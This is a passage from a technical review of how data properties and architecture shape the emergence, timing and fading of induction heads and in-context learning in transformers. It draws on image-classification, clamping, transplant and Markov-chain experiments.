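The number of classes mattered too. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context accuracy improved as the number of classes went from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the characters. In-weights accuracy fell, partly because each class appears less often when there are more of them. But even after the same number of exposures per class, the model with 1,600 classes had learned far less in its weights. The result for 12,800 classes is slightly harder to interpret, because some characters look the same after a rotation or flip and so have more than one label.

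In another experiment, each class had several possible labels, and the researchers picked one at random to use throughout each sequence. More labels per class improved in-context learning. The researchers also compared classes with a single fixed image, classes with added pixel noise, and full classes of 20 drawings. More variation within a class improved in-context learning too, which surprised them because it makes the images harder to match. However, variation hampered memorising more than matching.

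In all these experiments, models that did well on one test did poorly on the other. The exception came when some classes were much more common than others. In a Zipfian distribution, the probability of a class depends on its rank x in order of frequency:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{a}}$$

With a = 0, all 12,800 classes were equally common, and the models learned from context but not in their weights. With a = 1, which is close to the value for words in natural languages, they did well on the in-context test and also memorised the ten most common classes, but never the rare ones. Steeper distributions removed in-context learning, probably because rare classes made up too little of the data for the models to gain much from matching. By the formula, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of the data at a = 1 and 94% at a = 2.

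In the main test, Chan and colleagues scored the a = 1 models only on the labels 0 and 1. When they included all possible labels, in-context accuracy was relatively low, though still well above chance. The models could tell which of the two context labels was right, but often gave a label that wasn't in the context.

The architecture mattered as well as the data. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never scored above chance on the in-context test, although the researchers matched them to the transformers in size and tried many training settings.

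These comparisons measure how well the models learned from context within 500,000 training steps. They show changes in the strength of this ability, but don't distinguish a shift in when it emerged from a change in how quickly it improved.

### Finding the induction head in a smaller network

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, simplified the task enough to trace the mechanism. Random vectors with 63 components replace the images. Each of K classes has a centre μ, and each item is a noisy copy of its class centre:

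$$x = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here η is random noise and ε sets the variation within a class. The classes share L = 32 labels, and a sequence has N = 8 item-label pairs before the query. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP that classifies the result. Items and labels are separate tokens, so finding the right label by matching requires a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

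Reddy varied the same properties as Chan and colleagues, with burstiness B now meaning the number of items from one class in a sequence.

| Change to the data | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy | Reddy's proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes (K) | Up | Down | Memorising is slower |
| More variation within a class (ε) | Up | Down | Memorising is slower |
| More items per class in a sequence (B) | Up | Down | Matching is faster to learn |
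| Zipfian classes with exponent 1 | High | High for common classes | Common classes suit memorising, rare ones suit matching |
| Some sequences non-bursty | Lost | High | Matching can't solve every sequence |

The last row seems to conflict with Chan and colleagues' results, because their models learned from context when 10% of sequences were non-bursty. Longer runs later suggested that their training may have stopped too early to show the final outcome.

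The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show when a head formed. To watch the head form, Reddy added sequences of new classes with random labels, which only in-context learning can solve. In one run they made up 80% of the training data. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then jumped to nearly 100%. During the slow rise, the network was learning to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, first-layer attention to the previous token and second-layer attention to the correct label appeared together. All six runs followed the same course.

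Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a formula containing three adjustable numbers and kept the classifier. The first number set how strongly each token attends to its predecessor, the second how strongly the query attends to a matching item's label, and the third how strongly the query attends to labels in general. This reduced model made the same jump, even when Reddy fixed the third number at zero. The other two numbers describe only an induction head, but with the classifier they reproduced all the effects of the data. This is good evidence that the properties Chan and colleagues identified can work through induction heads, at least in a network this small.

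### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

Reddy reduced the problem further, to a loss that depends on three numbers. Call them s₁ for attention to the previous token, s₂ for the strength of the match, and s₃ for how well the classifier turns the label it receives into a prediction. The first two determine how well the query fits the correct label:

$$y = s_2\,\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+N}$$

The fraction is the attention that the correct label pays to the item before it. A second softmax then turns y into the query's attention to that label, and the classifier scales the result:

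$$z = s_3\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = s_3\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}$$

The correct label leads the other labels in the context by z, and labels outside the context by z′. A third softmax gives the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \log\!\big(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\big)$$

With N = 8 and L = 32, the formula gives these values:

| s₁ (previous token) | s₂ (match) | s₃ (classifier) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
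| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 0.002 |

Raising s₁ from 0 to 5 makes no difference when s₂ is zero, but removes nearly all the remaining loss when the other two numbers are already in place. This matters because training changes each number in proportion to how much a small change would lower the loss. At the start, small changes to s₁ or s₂ have no effect. Only s₃ has a slope to follow, and it is a shallow one:

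$$\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)} = \frac{24}{544} \approx 0.04$$

So during the plateau, s₃ grows slowly while the classifier learns that the answer is one of the labels in the context. As s₃ grows, increasing s₂ begins to reduce the loss, and as s₂ grows, increasing s₁ does too. Each increase makes the loss steeper in the other two. The softmax sharpens the rise further, and once eʸ is comparable to 2N (16 here), the loss drops sharply, which Reddy calls a "cliff".

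The formula also predicts that the network loses its easy first step when every sequence contains all the labels (L = N). Knowing which labels are in the context then doesn't narrow down the answer, so the slope for s₃ disappears at the start. When Reddy tried this with eight labels, only two of six runs learned to match, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. The full two-layer network also learned reliably when L was larger than N but not when they were equal. In simulations with the formula, even the successful runs took much longer. Changing the number of labels can therefore shift when the head forms, or prevent it from forming, without any change in burstiness.

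The formula leaves out noise and treats all competing tokens alike. Reddy also points out that some language models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, which could align the classifier from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary. Experiments that hold parts of the circuit fixed during training test more directly which step causes the delay.

### A race between memorising and matching

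Reddy had suggested that the network learns both strategies independently, and that whichever reduces the loss first leaves less loss for the other to reduce. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked this out in a one-layer model. They put each item and its label into a single token, so the attention head could match and copy without a previous-token head, while an MLP memorised the labels.

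The model memorised the training items when there were fewer than about 10,000 different ones, and learned from context when there were more. This depended on how fast the MLP memorised the items rather than on its capacity, since separate tests showed that it could memorise up to 50,000 given enough time. The induction head learns from the errors that remain, so its progress slows as the MLP memorises more, and it never forms if the MLP finishes first.

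The time needed to memorise K items grew roughly as K to the power 0.7, while the time needed to learn matching grew in proportion to the context length N. Setting the two equal gives the number of items at which the outcome changes:

$$K^{*} \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

The measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the context length raises the number of items needed by a factor of about 2.7. Among about 250 runs near the threshold that differed only in their random seeds, almost all either learned from context fairly quickly or never did. If fewer runs learn from context, the average over runs falls, which could look like weaker in-context learning within each run.

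The number of classes has the same effect in very different hardware. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes a one-layer transformer made of transistors, in which training with 10 classes encouraged memorising more than training with 100 did.

Burstiness is a rather coarse measure. *Contrast Matters* (2026) replaces it with the degree of similarity between the context and the target. It finds that the context also needs contrasting examples, because without them the model may learn to copy labels indiscriminately. Work on natural text instead separates how often tokens recur from how reliably the same token follows each one.

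### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps. They used 1,600 classes and only bursty sequences, so matching was enough to solve every training example. Even so, in-context accuracy rose and then fell towards chance, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have shown the decline.

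Deeper models did not retain in-context learning any better. More classes raised its peak and slowed its decline. A Zipfian distribution with exponent 1 delayed the peak considerably and slowed the decline, while an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning altogether. More drawings per class raised the peak but made the decline steeper, at least between 10 and 20 drawings.

Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, offer an explanation based on error rates for why a model stops copying labels from its context even though copying works. The error of a memorised answer keeps shrinking as the model sees more examples of a class. Copying has a minimum error whenever the context contains irrelevant labels, because attention never ignores them completely. Memorising therefore eventually becomes more accurate than copying, and this happens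 first for common classes. In their experiments, in-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones. Doubling the noise in the items kept memorised answers from becoming reliable, and in-context learning lasted.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also helped. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a moderate penalty prevented the decline for as long as they trained. A penalty on the MLPs or the image encoder slowed the decline, but a penalty on only the attention layers did not. Nguyen and Reddy's theory partly fits these results, since in-context learning fades in their model when the penalty falls mainly on the attention head. But their reduced model keeps in-context learning when the head has no penalty, whereas Singh and colleagues saw it fade without any penalty at all. Reddy's original two-layer network also kept it.

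### What happens to the heads

The fading experiments of 2023 measured behaviour. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer attention-only model and examined the model's internals. Each sequence had two image-label pairs before the query, and the researchers swapped the two labels to see which strategy the model was using. Early in training the model followed the swapped labels, but later it gave the label it had learned for the query character.

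In the later strategy, the model recalled which of the labels in the context belonged to the query and copied that one. When the correct label was missing from the context, it did little better than chance, so it was not relying on memory alone.

The second layer mostly worked the same way throughout this change, with its heads still attending to a label and copying it. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position, so the second layer no longer received information about which image came before each label. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the model, its behaviour at each stage hardly changed. A measure of copying alone would not detect that the second-layer heads no longer find a label by what preceded it. Singh and colleagues still call them induction heads, but for this reason they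 no longer meet the definition used here.

When Singh and colleagues gave characters new random labels in every sequence, matching was the only useful strategy, yet training plateaued for a long time. With fixed labels, in-context learning appeared quickly. The shared second layer also helps explain this difference, because learning to memorise seems to build copying heads that matching can use too. Chan and colleagues had found that giving each class several labels strengthened in-context learning. Varying the labels can therefore favour matching over memorising, but removing fixed labels entirely can delay the start of matching.

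In the 2025 experiments, in-context learning also lasted without a weight penalty when one of the context images was exactly the same as the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. Each class still had 20 drawings, so memorising was no easier than before. The exact copy made matching more accurate, and the model no longer gained by abandoning it. The result also held in a 12-layer model.

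But fading may not require competition between circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied sequences of numbers generated by linear rules, with a limited set of rules in training. They used kernel regression, which can't form circuits because its features are fixed. As the amount of data grew, its predictions on new rules were accurate at first, then got worse as it fitted the training rules more exactly. On this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorised one. The task involves no copying of tokens, so the result doesn't explain why induction heads in particular would change, but it does show that fading alone is weak evidence of two competing circuits.

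### Does it happen in language models?

Architecture affects both when in-context learning starts and how much it fades. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reproduced the fading on Omniglot and compared an ordinary 12-layer transformer with two alternatives, one that started with 4 layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that applied the same 4 layers three times. Both alternatives kept more of their in-context learning than the ordinary model but memorised less. When labels changed in every sequence, both also acquired in-context learning earlier, though all the models ended near 100%.

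There is less evidence that in-context learning fades in ordinary language models. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the in-context learning score stayed level after the phase change. Natural language has a large vocabulary and a roughly Zipfian distribution, both of which delayed fading in the image task, so the decline might begin only after training usually ends. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest case in text. It tested whether BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, could work out a word's part of speech from context. This ability fell to chance after fairly little training for words the models had never seen, and declined much more slowly for familiar words.

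Bryan Chan and colleagues produced a smaller effect on purpose in Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions and answers about where people live, including one that said Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then asked again, with a prompt that said the person lived somewhere else. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one.

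## Holding parts of the circuit fixed to see what the data slows down

In most of the image experiments, a model could either memorise labels or match images, so a change to the data that helped the induction head might have done so only by making memorising harder. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using a task that only matching can solve. They also controlled what chosen parts of the network did throughout training, so they could test which part of the circuit a change in the data slows down.

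### A task that only matching can solve

Each sequence contained two Omniglot images with their labels, then repeated one of the images as the query, for example "A 0 B 1 A". By default there were 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five labels. The researchers randomly reassigned the labels for every sequence, so memorising a character's label didn't help. The models had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and only the answer to the query counted towards the loss. A standard training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

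An even guess among five labels gives a loss of log 5, or about 1.61 nats. As in Reddy's network, the model first learns to guess between the labels in the context, which lowers the loss to log 2, or about 0.69. The loss stays there for a long time. Then it drops abruptly towards zero and accuracy becomes nearly perfect, as heads in the second layer start attending to the correct label.

### Several heads do the same job

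In the run that Singh and colleagues examined most closely, one second-layer head, Head 3, became an induction head first and stayed the strongest. With the other seven second-layer heads switched off, the model still answered 98% of the training sequences correctly. With only Head 2 on, it answered 75% correctly. When the researchers switched the heads back on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell each time, even when they left Head 3 out, so the heads' contributions add up.

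The extra heads affect timing. A network trained with only Head 3 in its second layer still learned the task, but its phase change came later. Adding any one of the other heads made the loss curve nearly match that of the full network. The architecture caused this shift, since the data were the same.

The extra heads may form because they correct the mistakes of the first one, Head 3. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. On the sequences that Head 3 got wrong, the other heads did worse than usual, which suggests that those sequences were harder. But Head 3 was relatively bad at copying labels 1 and 3, and two heads that formed later almost never got those labels wrong once the researchers corrected their attention.

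The first layer was redundant too. It had three previous-token heads, and one of them supplied three different induction heads. Removing the three one at a time made only that one look important, because the others covered for each other. The remaining five first-layer heads turned out to help with copying:

| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy with second-layer attention preserved | Accuracy with second-layer values preserved |
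|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.9% | 69.9% |
| The other five | 34.3% | 99.3% |

The previous-token heads therefore affect where the induction heads attend, and the other five heads affect what they copy. In the textbook circuit, the first layer affects only where the induction heads attend.

### Supplying part of the circuit during training

In checkpoints saved during normal training, one part of a circuit may appear to develop abruptly only because it could not develop until the other parts had. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem with a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced certain activations with those a perfect component would produce, while the rest of the network learned as usual. If the rest then learns quickly, the lack of that component had been slowing it down.

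The researchers call their software "artificial optogenetics", after a neuroscience technique that uses light to control chosen neurons. The software fixes activations rather than weights because fixing weights can give misleading results. Two trained first layers can carry the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read. When the researchers froze a trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if both layers had started from the same random seed.

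For the main experiments they kept only Head 3 active in the second layer. They divided the circuit into small operations, clamped different combinations, and concluded that three subcircuits determine the phase change:

| Subcircuit | What it does | On the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Attends to the previous token and copies it forward | Marks 0 as "preceded by A" and 1 as "preceded by B" |
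| Matching | Compares the query with these marks | The final A matches the mark on 0, so attention goes to 0 |
| Copying | Passes the attended label to the output | Raises the logit of 0 |

The researchers built each clamp differently. To supply the first layer and matching together, they set Head 3's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. To supply copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's output. To supply the first layer alone, they ran the second layer on "A A 0 B A", in which each context token after the first is replaced by the token before it, and recorded its attention. They then applied this attention to the original sequence.

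| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then the usual drop |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Nearly everything | Little change |
| First layer | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, lasting just over a third as long |
| Copying | First layer and matching | A small plateau, then a drop lasting about a quarter as long |
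| First layer and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential decline |

Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a sign that an induction head will soon form, but the second row shows that this sign can mislead. Perfect attention from the first training step hardly changed the outcome. The previous-token head must also copy the token forward, and the second layer must learn to read it.

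The researchers also supplied imperfect attention patterns. With perfect attention to the correct label, the loss fell smoothly. As they moved the pattern closer to an even split between the two labels, the loss fell more slowly, and its curve gradually returned to a plateau followed by a drop. A partly formed subcircuit therefore gives the others part of the benefit of a fully formed one.

No clamp left the first layer as the only part still learning, so the evidence that it also develops smoothly is indirect. The first-layer clamp also makes the task slightly easier than a real first layer would, because it keeps each token separate from the copy of the previous token instead of adding them into one vector.

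### How smooth parts add up to a jump

As in Reddy's reduced model, each part of the circuit learns slowly until the others are in place. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with three vectors that must all be right for their product to be right. The idea also works with three single numbers a, b and c, each of which should reach 1:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

Training raises a at a rate of

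$$(1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. Clamping does the same thing to the network. The table gives the time, in arbitrary units, that the product takes to reach 10% and 90% of its target:

| Numbers left to learn | Product at the start | Time to 10% | Time to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.001 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
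| Two | 0.01 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| One | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 |

Going from 10% to 90% takes about two units in every case, but the wait beforehand varies. It takes up four fifths of the time when there are three numbers to learn and disappears when there is one. On a graph, this wait is the plateau before the phase change. Near zero, raising all three numbers by a small amount ε lowers the loss only in proportion to ε³, compared with ε² for two numbers.

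In the real network, supplying the first layer also made the drop itself shorter, which this simple version does not reproduce. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* isolates the circuit another way, by training only the three numbers that form the induction head and holding the other 16 at zero. The head emerged in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

### More classes slow matching, and more labels slow copying

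Singh and colleagues then varied the number of classes (characters) and the number of labels, and found that increasing either delayed the phase change. They describe the effect as mostly a shift, with the drop coming later. Batch size and sequence length did not change, so the delay is the same whether measured in steps or tokens.

To find the cause, they supplied two subcircuits at a time and measured how quickly the third one learned:

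| Data intervention | Whole circuit | Matching alone | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Later | Slower | About as fast |
| More labels | Later | About as fast | Much slower |

Their explanation is that telling more characters apart takes more precise matching, and telling more labels apart takes more precise copying. Each head works with vectors of only eight components, which plausibly limits its precision.

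Both interventions also add variety to the training data. With C classes and L labels, the number of different training sequences is

$$1.6\,C(C-1)\,L(L-1)$$

which comes to 78,400 in the default setting. Doubling the classes would raise it to 316,800, and doubling the labels to 352,800. The delay could therefore have come from the model seeing each sequence less often. But that should slow matching and copying alike, whichever number the researchers raised, and instead each intervention slowed a different subcircuit.

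Supplying only the first layer would not have revealed this, because matching and copying together took longer under both interventions. The researchers did not test how the data affect the first layer on its own. The results held for most initialisations they tried, but in some, a full network learned as quickly with 15 labels as with 10.

Chan and colleagues found that more classes strengthened in-context learning, because they slowed memorising. Here the labels change in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't solve the task, and adding classes only delays matching. The same change to the data can thus help or delay induction heads, depending on whether the model has another way to solve the task.

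Using fewer labels does not always help, either. Reddy's network had trouble when every label appeared in every context. When Singh and colleagues used only two labels, they sometimes found "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the wrong label. The network copied both labels and then subtracted the wrong one, which solves the task without an induction head. A prefix-matching score would not detect this strategy.

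The 2024 experiments used one drawing per character, so they don't show how variation within a class affects timing. In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained a model on 12,800 classes with 20 drawings of each, and it stalled when they reassigned the labels for every sequence. The obstacle was the second layer and output weights, because the rest of the network learned quickly once the researchers fixed these at values from a model trained with constant labels. But the experiment changed both the number of classes and the number of drawings, so it can't separate their effects.

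The supplied second layer enabled matching even when it came from a model that had never been able to use matching, but only if its weights were saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that model's training. Singh and colleagues suggest that weights saved later had become too specialised.

### How far the results carry over to text

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in a language model, reported in *What Survives the Reset*. Before training a 12-layer, 127-million-parameter model on English, they gave it parts of an induction circuit from a "donor" model already trained on 100 million words of English. They replaced the vocabulary and its embeddings so that only the inner layers could carry anything over. Unlike clamped activations, the transplanted weights could change during training.

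After 30 million words, the researchers measured how much of the full donor's advantage in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) each transplant provided:

| Transplanted parts | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
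| The same six heads without the first layer | 15% |

Induction heads without previous-token heads were hardly more useful than random ones, which is consistent with each part of the circuit needing the others. The first layer mattered because its MLP adds the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use that vector to attend by position instead of by content. Without it, the strongest previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This dependence doesn't arise in an attention-only model. Real language models may therefore have to learn more than three parts.

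Fittschen and colleagues also built a circuit by hand, using statistics from the donor but none of its weights. It gave the same advantage as the full donor, so the benefit came from the circuit and not from stored knowledge of English. In models that started from a full donor, the advantage peaked before ordinary models had formed induction heads and mostly disappeared once they did, after 15 to 30 million words. The transplant experiments measured perplexity at a single point, so they can't show whether a given part changed the emergence point or the slope.

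The evidence from text that the parts develop gradually is less direct. Xu measured how many independent directions each head's output used in three language models. For every head in the sample that became an induction head, this number was raised by the first checkpoint at which the head passed the test for induction, and sometimes earlier. This may be a sign that the circuit was forming, but the measurement is correlational and each model had only about ten checkpoints.

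Redundancy may work differently in text as well. In the 2025 image experiments, with thousands of fixed labels, the heads' contributions were no longer additive. Sharpening one head's attention improved that head's answers but often made the whole model worse. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that secondary induction heads kept their role when the training data changed, though some were much more sensitive than others. In Pythia-160M, roles moved between heads.

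Based on the finding about labels, Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to affect when the heads form, but their experiments with a smaller vocabulary tested only whether they formed. A test of timing would be harder to interpret in text, where the same tokens serve as both the items to match and the items to copy, so enlarging the vocabulary could slow both subcircuits at once. A larger vocabulary also packs more text into each token, which changes how often tokens repeat within a context.

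The labelled task also can't show why induction heads form in ordinary text, where copying is often wrong and simpler statistics, such as word frequencies, already predict part of what comes next.

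## Markov chain sequences: how easier statistics delay the heads

Markov chains let researchers study induction heads alongside simpler statistics while controlling exactly how much each one predicts. A Markov chain generates symbols one at a time, and the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. A transition table lists those probabilities. In this invented table for three symbols, B usually follows A:

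| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In a long sequence from this table, about 39% of the symbols are A, 51% are B and 10% are C.

If every training sequence came from this one table, a model could store the nine numbers in its weights and never need an induction head. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) ruled this out by drawing a new table for every sequence, with each row picked uniformly at random from all possible sets of probabilities. The same table practically never comes up twice, and earlier tables don't help predict the next one, so the model has to estimate the table from the sequence it is reading.

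An induction head can do this by spreading its attention evenly over all the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The average of what it copies then gives their frequencies. Edelman and colleagues call such a head a statistical induction head.

### Three predictions for one sequence

Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B B A C A B A. A model that knows nothing gives each symbol a probability of one third. A model that counts single symbols finds five As, four Bs and one C. A model that counts pairs looks only at what followed the four earlier As, which was B, B, C and B. Because the tables are uniformly random, the best estimate adds one to each count:

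$$P(\text{next}=j \mid \text{current}=i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of times j followed i, $N_i$ is the number of times anything followed i, and k is the number of symbols. For B this gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 3), or 0.57. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites recent work in which a marker at the start of the sequence supplies the extra counts.

| Method | A | B | C | Loss on long sequences |
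|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Single-symbol counts | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Pair counts | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| True probabilities | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The last column gives the average loss in nats once the sequence is long enough for the counts to settle. Single-symbol counting ranks A first here, although A rarely follows itself. It still achieves just over half of the possible improvement over guessing, and it needs only one layer that attends evenly to the whole sequence.

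Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 symbols, mostly with two or three different symbols. The loss fell quickly to the level of single-symbol counting, stayed nearly flat for a long time, then dropped again, almost to the best possible value. During this second drop, the model's predictions shifted from those of single-symbol counting towards those of pair counting. By the end, the attention patterns in both layers matched the induction circuit. All ten runs with different random seeds went through these stages, though at somewhat different times. One-layer models never got past single-symbol counting, even with eight times as much training.

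The same pattern appears with longer dependencies. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer first guessed evenly among the symbols, then predicted from the frequencies of single symbols, then pairs, and finally triples. Models with one head per layer did no better than pair counting.

### Does the easier solution cause the delay?

The order of the stages doesn't settle this, since the pair solution might take just as long to form without an easier one. Edelman and colleagues therefore varied how useful single-symbol counts were, using tables with two symbols. At one extreme, the two rows of the table were nearly identical, so the previous symbol hardly mattered and single-symbol counts were close to optimal. At the other, the rows were nearly mirror images, as here:

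| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When the tables are balanced, both symbols are equally common in the long run, so counting them predicts the next symbol no better than guessing. Models trained on these tables learned much faster and skipped the long plateau, even when the researchers tested them on the original mixture of tables. The main effect was a shift in the timing of the second drop in the loss. This evidence comes from the loss curve, not from a score for the heads themselves.

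However, balancing the tables also makes pairs more informative. The squared difference between the two rows' probabilities for the same next symbol averages 1/6 in the original tables and about 1/3 in the balanced ones. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from a stronger signal about pairs rather than the absence of an easier solution.

A calculation in a simplified model supports the idea that the easier solution causes some of the delay. This model has one set of weights for how far back the first layer looks and another for which symbols the second layer matches. The first training update correctly pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols. But it pushes the first layer towards the current position instead of the previous one, which leads to single-symbol counting while the second layer is still undeveloped. The previous position gains the most weight only at the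 second update, when matching has begun. With balanced tables, the main part of the push towards the current position disappears.

The simplified model is an imperfect guide to the full transformer, because it spent little or no time on the single-symbol plateau during training. But its first layer developed a tendency to look back an odd number of positions, although only looking back by one is useful, and this correctly predicted the same tendency in the full transformer.

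### Why training stalls and then moves on

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain the plateaus by showing that the slope of the loss almost vanishes at each simpler solution. For any weight θ, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\langle\, p_\theta(x)-p(x),\ \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}\Big\rangle$$

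where x is the sequence so far, $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's set of predicted probabilities and $p(x)$ is the true one. The angle brackets multiply the two lists symbol by symbol and add up the results. The slope is therefore the average product of the model's errors and the effect of a small change in the weight.

For the three-symbol table above, a single-symbol counter always gives B a probability of about 0.51. This is too low after A, where the true value is 0.8, and too high after B and C, where it is 0.3 and 0.4. Weighted by how often each symbol occurs, these errors average to zero. A small change to the model's weights at this solution shifts the prediction the same way whatever the previous symbol was, so it can't reduce the errors, and the gradient is almost zero.

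The proof applies to a simplified two-layer transformer in the limit of infinitely long sequences and very large weights. Varre and colleagues saw matching stages when they trained a model on sequences of 32 symbols. Two first-layer heads attended evenly to everything, then both to the previous symbol, and finally one switched to the symbol before that. The result explains why training stays at a simpler solution for a while, but not for how long.

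Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, calculated how training escapes the first plateau. Their reduced model has two main numbers, δ for attention to the previous symbol and β for second-layer matching. As in Reddy's earlier model of the image task, neither number helps much without the other. But in sequences of finite length, each number also has a slight slope of its own:

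$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}$$

N is the sequence length, and $H_N$ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which grows like log N. I and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the tables.

The slope for δ exists because a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to a symbol after two steps, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little even before the second layer can use it properly. The slope for β exists because a symbol that often follows A tends to have slightly more As before it, and a first layer that attends evenly preserves a faint trace of this. Once δ and β are both large enough, the loss drops sharply.

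To test the first explanation, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random draw. This removed the tendency to return but kept the longer-range patterns. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, so it grew more slowly at first. A statistic that the finished head doesn't use can therefore help the head start to form, while single-symbol counts seem to delay it.

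The theory also predicts a shift when sequences get longer. If every position counts towards the loss, the number of steps before the head forms grows roughly as

$$\frac{2N}{(\log N)^2}$$

By this formula, going from 256 to 1,024 symbols would require about 2.6 times as many steps and, at the same batch size, 10 times as many tokens. The prediction held for plain gradient descent with relative position encodings, but not for more sophisticated optimisers and encodings.

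### Pairs that hold everywhere are learned first

The chains above change with every sequence, but ordinary text also has pairs that hold nearly everywhere, such as "q" followed by "u". *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combined both kinds of pattern. Most characters in its sequences followed one fixed table of pair frequencies from Shakespeare's text. Each sequence also had a few "trigger" characters, and each trigger was always followed by the same output character within that sequence. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in the next. A model could store the ordinary pairs in its weights, but it had to find the trigger pairs in context.

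Two-layer transformers predicted the repeated outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. One-layer models managed about 55%. The two-layer models learned the ordinary pairs quickly and formed the induction head later. Several choices about the data affected how quickly they learned to copy in context:

| Data choice | Effect on in-context copying | Suggested cause |
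|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers per sequence | Slower learning | Output weights learn slowly |
| Only rare characters as fixed triggers | Slower learning | Output weights learn slowly |
| Different triggers in each sequence | Slower learning | Matching weights learn slowly |
| Outputs drawn from ordinary pairs | Lower accuracy on unusual outputs | Less varied training data |

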